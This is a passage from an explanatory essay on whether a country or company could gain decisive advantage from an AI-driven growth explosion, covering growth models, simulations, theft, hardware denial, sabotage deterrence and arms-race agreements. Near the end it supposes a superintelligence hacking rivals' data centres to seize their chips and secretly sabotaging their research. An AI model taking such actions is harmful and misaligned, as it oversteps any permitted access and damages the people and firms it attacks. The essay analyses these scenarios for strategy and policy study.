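In the first row, one company might pull far ahead before anyone else can stop it. In the second, the Dutch government or a mirror maker in Germany could slow the explosion by refusing to deliver. In the third, countries with heavy industry and permissive rules gain influence, which Forethought thinks may favour authoritarian governments.

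Control of the later loops may not last, however. A company that had just gained several orders of magnitude in software could offer suppliers cures, inventions or a great deal of money, and might get what it wanted without owning a factory. It might also find a way to make good chips without the scarcest machines. The table shows who could say no at the start, and that power is most useful to them if they use it early.

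### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A country might also reach dominance without attacking anyone, by growing faster than the others. Tom Davidson examines this route in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he calls speculative. If all countries grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes stay the same. But if AI and robots make an economy's growth rate rise with its size, the largest economy grows fastest and its share of the world economy keeps rising.

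Davidson uses the equation *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is an economy's starting output and *k* is the same for every economy. If one bloc starts with 60 per cent of world output and the other with 40, then by the time the first has grown tenfold, the second has grown only two and a half times, and the first has 86 per cent of world output. When the first has grown a hundredfold, it has 98 per cent. The equation makes output infinite at a finite time, so it must fail eventually. Once both blocs double at the fastest possible rate, the ratio of their outputs stops changing, but by then it could be very large.

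Trade makes this harder for a single country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if the other three-quarters traded with one another, they would be the larger economy and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. The United States and its allies together already produce that much. The United States alone might reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold in the Industrial Revolution. If the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's rose as much, from 1:3 to 8:3, the United States would produce roughly 70 per cent of world output.

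No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would mean rediscovering things like ASML's methods. Davidson supposes this might reduce everyone's output to a third. That would be a disaster today, but an economy that doubled every year would recover in 19 months, and one that doubled every week would recover in 11 days. He also considers whether members of a dominant bloc would worry that a majority of them might later cut off the rest. He thinks a shared ideology could hold the bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

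The objection Davidson finds fairly convincing is that other countries could copy the leader's technology. Followers can adopt inventions without paying for the research, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. An American superintelligence would also earn the most by working with existing factories, and most of those are abroad. It might tell workers in Germany how to build robots with German machines, and the robots would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block very profitable sales by its own companies. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology at home.

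Even economic dominance might be temporary, because the leader would reach the limits of technology first and the others would then catch up. Davidson thinks a leader could make its position permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. It is unclear whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could claim more than 60 per cent of those resources.

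Davidson extends the argument to a single company. Suppose it acquires $1 trillion of self-copying machinery and keeps its monopoly on the best AI for nine more months. If the machinery doubles every month, it grows to $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital in the rest of the world. If it doubles once a year, as he expects soon after human-level AI, it grows to $1.7 trillion. He later added that a company might start from the more capable AI that exists after a software explosion, which would make monthly doubling more plausible.

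One idea raised in the podcast with Davidson and MacAskill is that having twice a rival's output could mean a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. Output has recently taken about 30 years to double. But a country can have twice a rival's output without being 30 years ahead in technology. In 1949 the American economy was more than twice as large as the Soviet one, yet the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb that year, four years after the United States.

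#### When a lead feeds itself

Sytsma's model helps show when a head start fades and when it grows. It tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in technology, hardware and how widely they use the technology. The leader gets a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. After that, the outside advantage fades and only the feedback remains.

In one kind of feedback, wide use of AI produces experience that improves the technology, and better technology brings wider use. The leader's advantage grows if the product of these two effects exceeds the product of the rates at which its gaps in technology and use would otherwise close. If each gap would close at 20 per cent a year, the product of the rates is 0.04, so the lead grows when both effects have a strength of 0.3 (a product of 0.09) and fades when both have a strength of 0.1 (a product of 0.01).

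In the simulations, this process usually ran into a shortage of hardware. The shortage slowed the leader but could also protect its lead (Sytsma calls this a moat), because the leader was richer and could buy more of the available hardware.

The length of the head start had a modest effect on the simulated races. About a fifth returned to parity whether it lasted 3 months or 24. Where investment could adjust quickly, the share in which the leader ended up with 100 times the follower's income within 20 years rose from 46 per cent with a 3-month head start to 62 per cent with 24 months. These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on how the simulations set the feedback of technology on itself. Its value is drawn evenly from a range that is five-eighths positive, so a technological lead reinforces itself by assumption in most of the races, including 96 per cent of those that ended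 in a hundredfold gap.

### What rivals can do

#### Copying and theft

A rival can train its own model on the outputs of the leader's model, take apart a robot it has bought, or steal the leader's trained model. A comment under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* objects that Davidson overrates these methods, because ideas spread at a human pace. If the leader were making progress at 100 times the normal speed, information that took four months to leak would be out of date by the equivalent of 33 years of normal progress.

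This argument works well for gossip, publications and engineers who change jobs. It is weaker for the theft of a finished model, which contains all the progress up to that day. A rival that could steal a model every month would stay within about a month of the leader in software, however fast research went. With weekly doubling, though, a month's lag is still a factor of 20, and the rival would need enough chips to run the stolen model.

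#### Withholding hardware

Rivals and suppliers can refuse to sell the first mover chips, lithography machines or power equipment, and a rich rival can buy them first. Both tactics affect only hardware the first mover does not have yet, so they work best early.

Sytsma tested a policy in which the follower waits until the leader has five times its income, then tries to slow the leader's research, restrict its access to hardware and limit its reinvestment. In races where the leader's technology improves itself, even the strongest version of this policy prevented a hundredfold gap in only 12 per cent of cases, and otherwise delayed it by about a year. The policy worked much better where the lead came from accumulating hardware. There might be little time to act before the ratio reaches five. If both sides start at the same size, the formula gives that ratio for a lead of 28 months when industry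 doubles every year and ten weeks when it doubles every month.

#### Sabotage

A government that expects to lose everything may prefer to attack. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, proposed with former Google head Eric Schmidt and AI executive Alexandr Wang that states should base a stable balance on this threat. Under their proposal, no state would try to gain sole control of superintelligence because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with spying and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. They compare the arrangement to nuclear deterrence and combine it with measures to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to strengthen a country's own chip industry.

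The threat is serious because data centres take a long time to build. They are large, fixed and easy to find, and the equipment around them is slow to replace. If buyers of large transformers wait nearly two and a half years, as they did in 2025, an attacker who destroyed the transformers at one site could delay the site for a long time at little cost, though the owner might bring in generators, as xAI did.

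Critics doubt that states could detect a rival's intelligence explosion in time. Nuclear deterrence works partly because a missile launch is unmistakable, whereas a software intelligence explosion might look like a normal busy period at an AI company. States have not agreed how much progress would justify an attack, so one could strike too early while another believed it was still safe. Bombing would also not destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere. A state that expected sabotage would have a reason to hide its project, disperse it or finish it faster.

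The threat might also start the war it is meant to prevent. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that racing is self-defeating for this reason. The race is attractive if superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage, but in that case, if states care above all about survival, a rival that sees itself losing has a strong reason to attack first. Katzke and Futerman also warn that the winner could lose control of its AI and that the race could undermine liberal democracy.

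#### Agreement

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two states each get 4 points if both hold back and 2 if both race, and a state that holds back alone gets 0. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state that races alone gets 5, so racing is better whatever the other does. If the risks of war and loss of control reduce that 5 to 3, a state does best to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same, so the problem becomes how to establish that trust.

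If a leader believes it can win safely, the value it places on racing alone returns to 5. Katzke and Futerman's case for cooperation therefore depends on governments taking the dangers of winning seriously.

Long build times make an agreement on AI easier to check. Inspectors can count factories, lithography machines and data centres, and a state that broke the agreement by building more would need many months to do so, giving the others time to respond. Inspectors would find it much harder to verify that nobody is improving software on existing chips. The talks on the Baruch Plan failed over inspections even though making atomic bombs requires large plants. An agreement might therefore have to cover how states use their existing chips, as well as how many they build.

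### An advantage made only of software

An attack made entirely through computers would skip the time needed to build hardware. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* compares routes to dominance partly by the materials they need. Nuclear weapons need plutonium or enriched uranium and biological weapons need a laboratory, but cyberweapons need only a computer. Pimpale also asks how long someone would need to control a superintelligence to succeed. A few hours might be enough for a rogue employee with a cyberweapon, but not for one who had to build anything physical.

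A superintelligence that hacked into other companies' data centres could use their chips, gaining in days the hardware that its owner would otherwise spend years building. It could also copy or secretly sabotage rivals' research. Better software might improve an army's existing weapons, for example by letting one operator direct thousands of drones.

Whether any of this would give the first mover a decisive advantage is less clear. The victims could unplug the hijacked chips once they noticed, and many military systems have no connection to the internet. Defenders with AI only a few months older could find and repair some of the same weaknesses. Above all, a state with nuclear weapons could still retaliate.

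Removing that last obstacle would again depend on hardware. A disarming first strike would require the attacker to find submarines and mobile launchers, hit them accurately and shoot down the missiles that survived. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale thinks AI could make this feasible if it sped up military research and made large space infrastructure, such as constellations of surveillance satellites, much cheaper. The attacker would still have to build and launch those satellites, and the target states would see it happening.

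The first mover might still use software to prolong its lead, which it could later turn into hardware. If a cyberattack stopped a rival's factories for one month, the first mover's lead would grow by a month. That would increase its capacity relative to the rival's by about 6 per cent if industry doubled every year, and multiply it by 20 if industry doubled every week.
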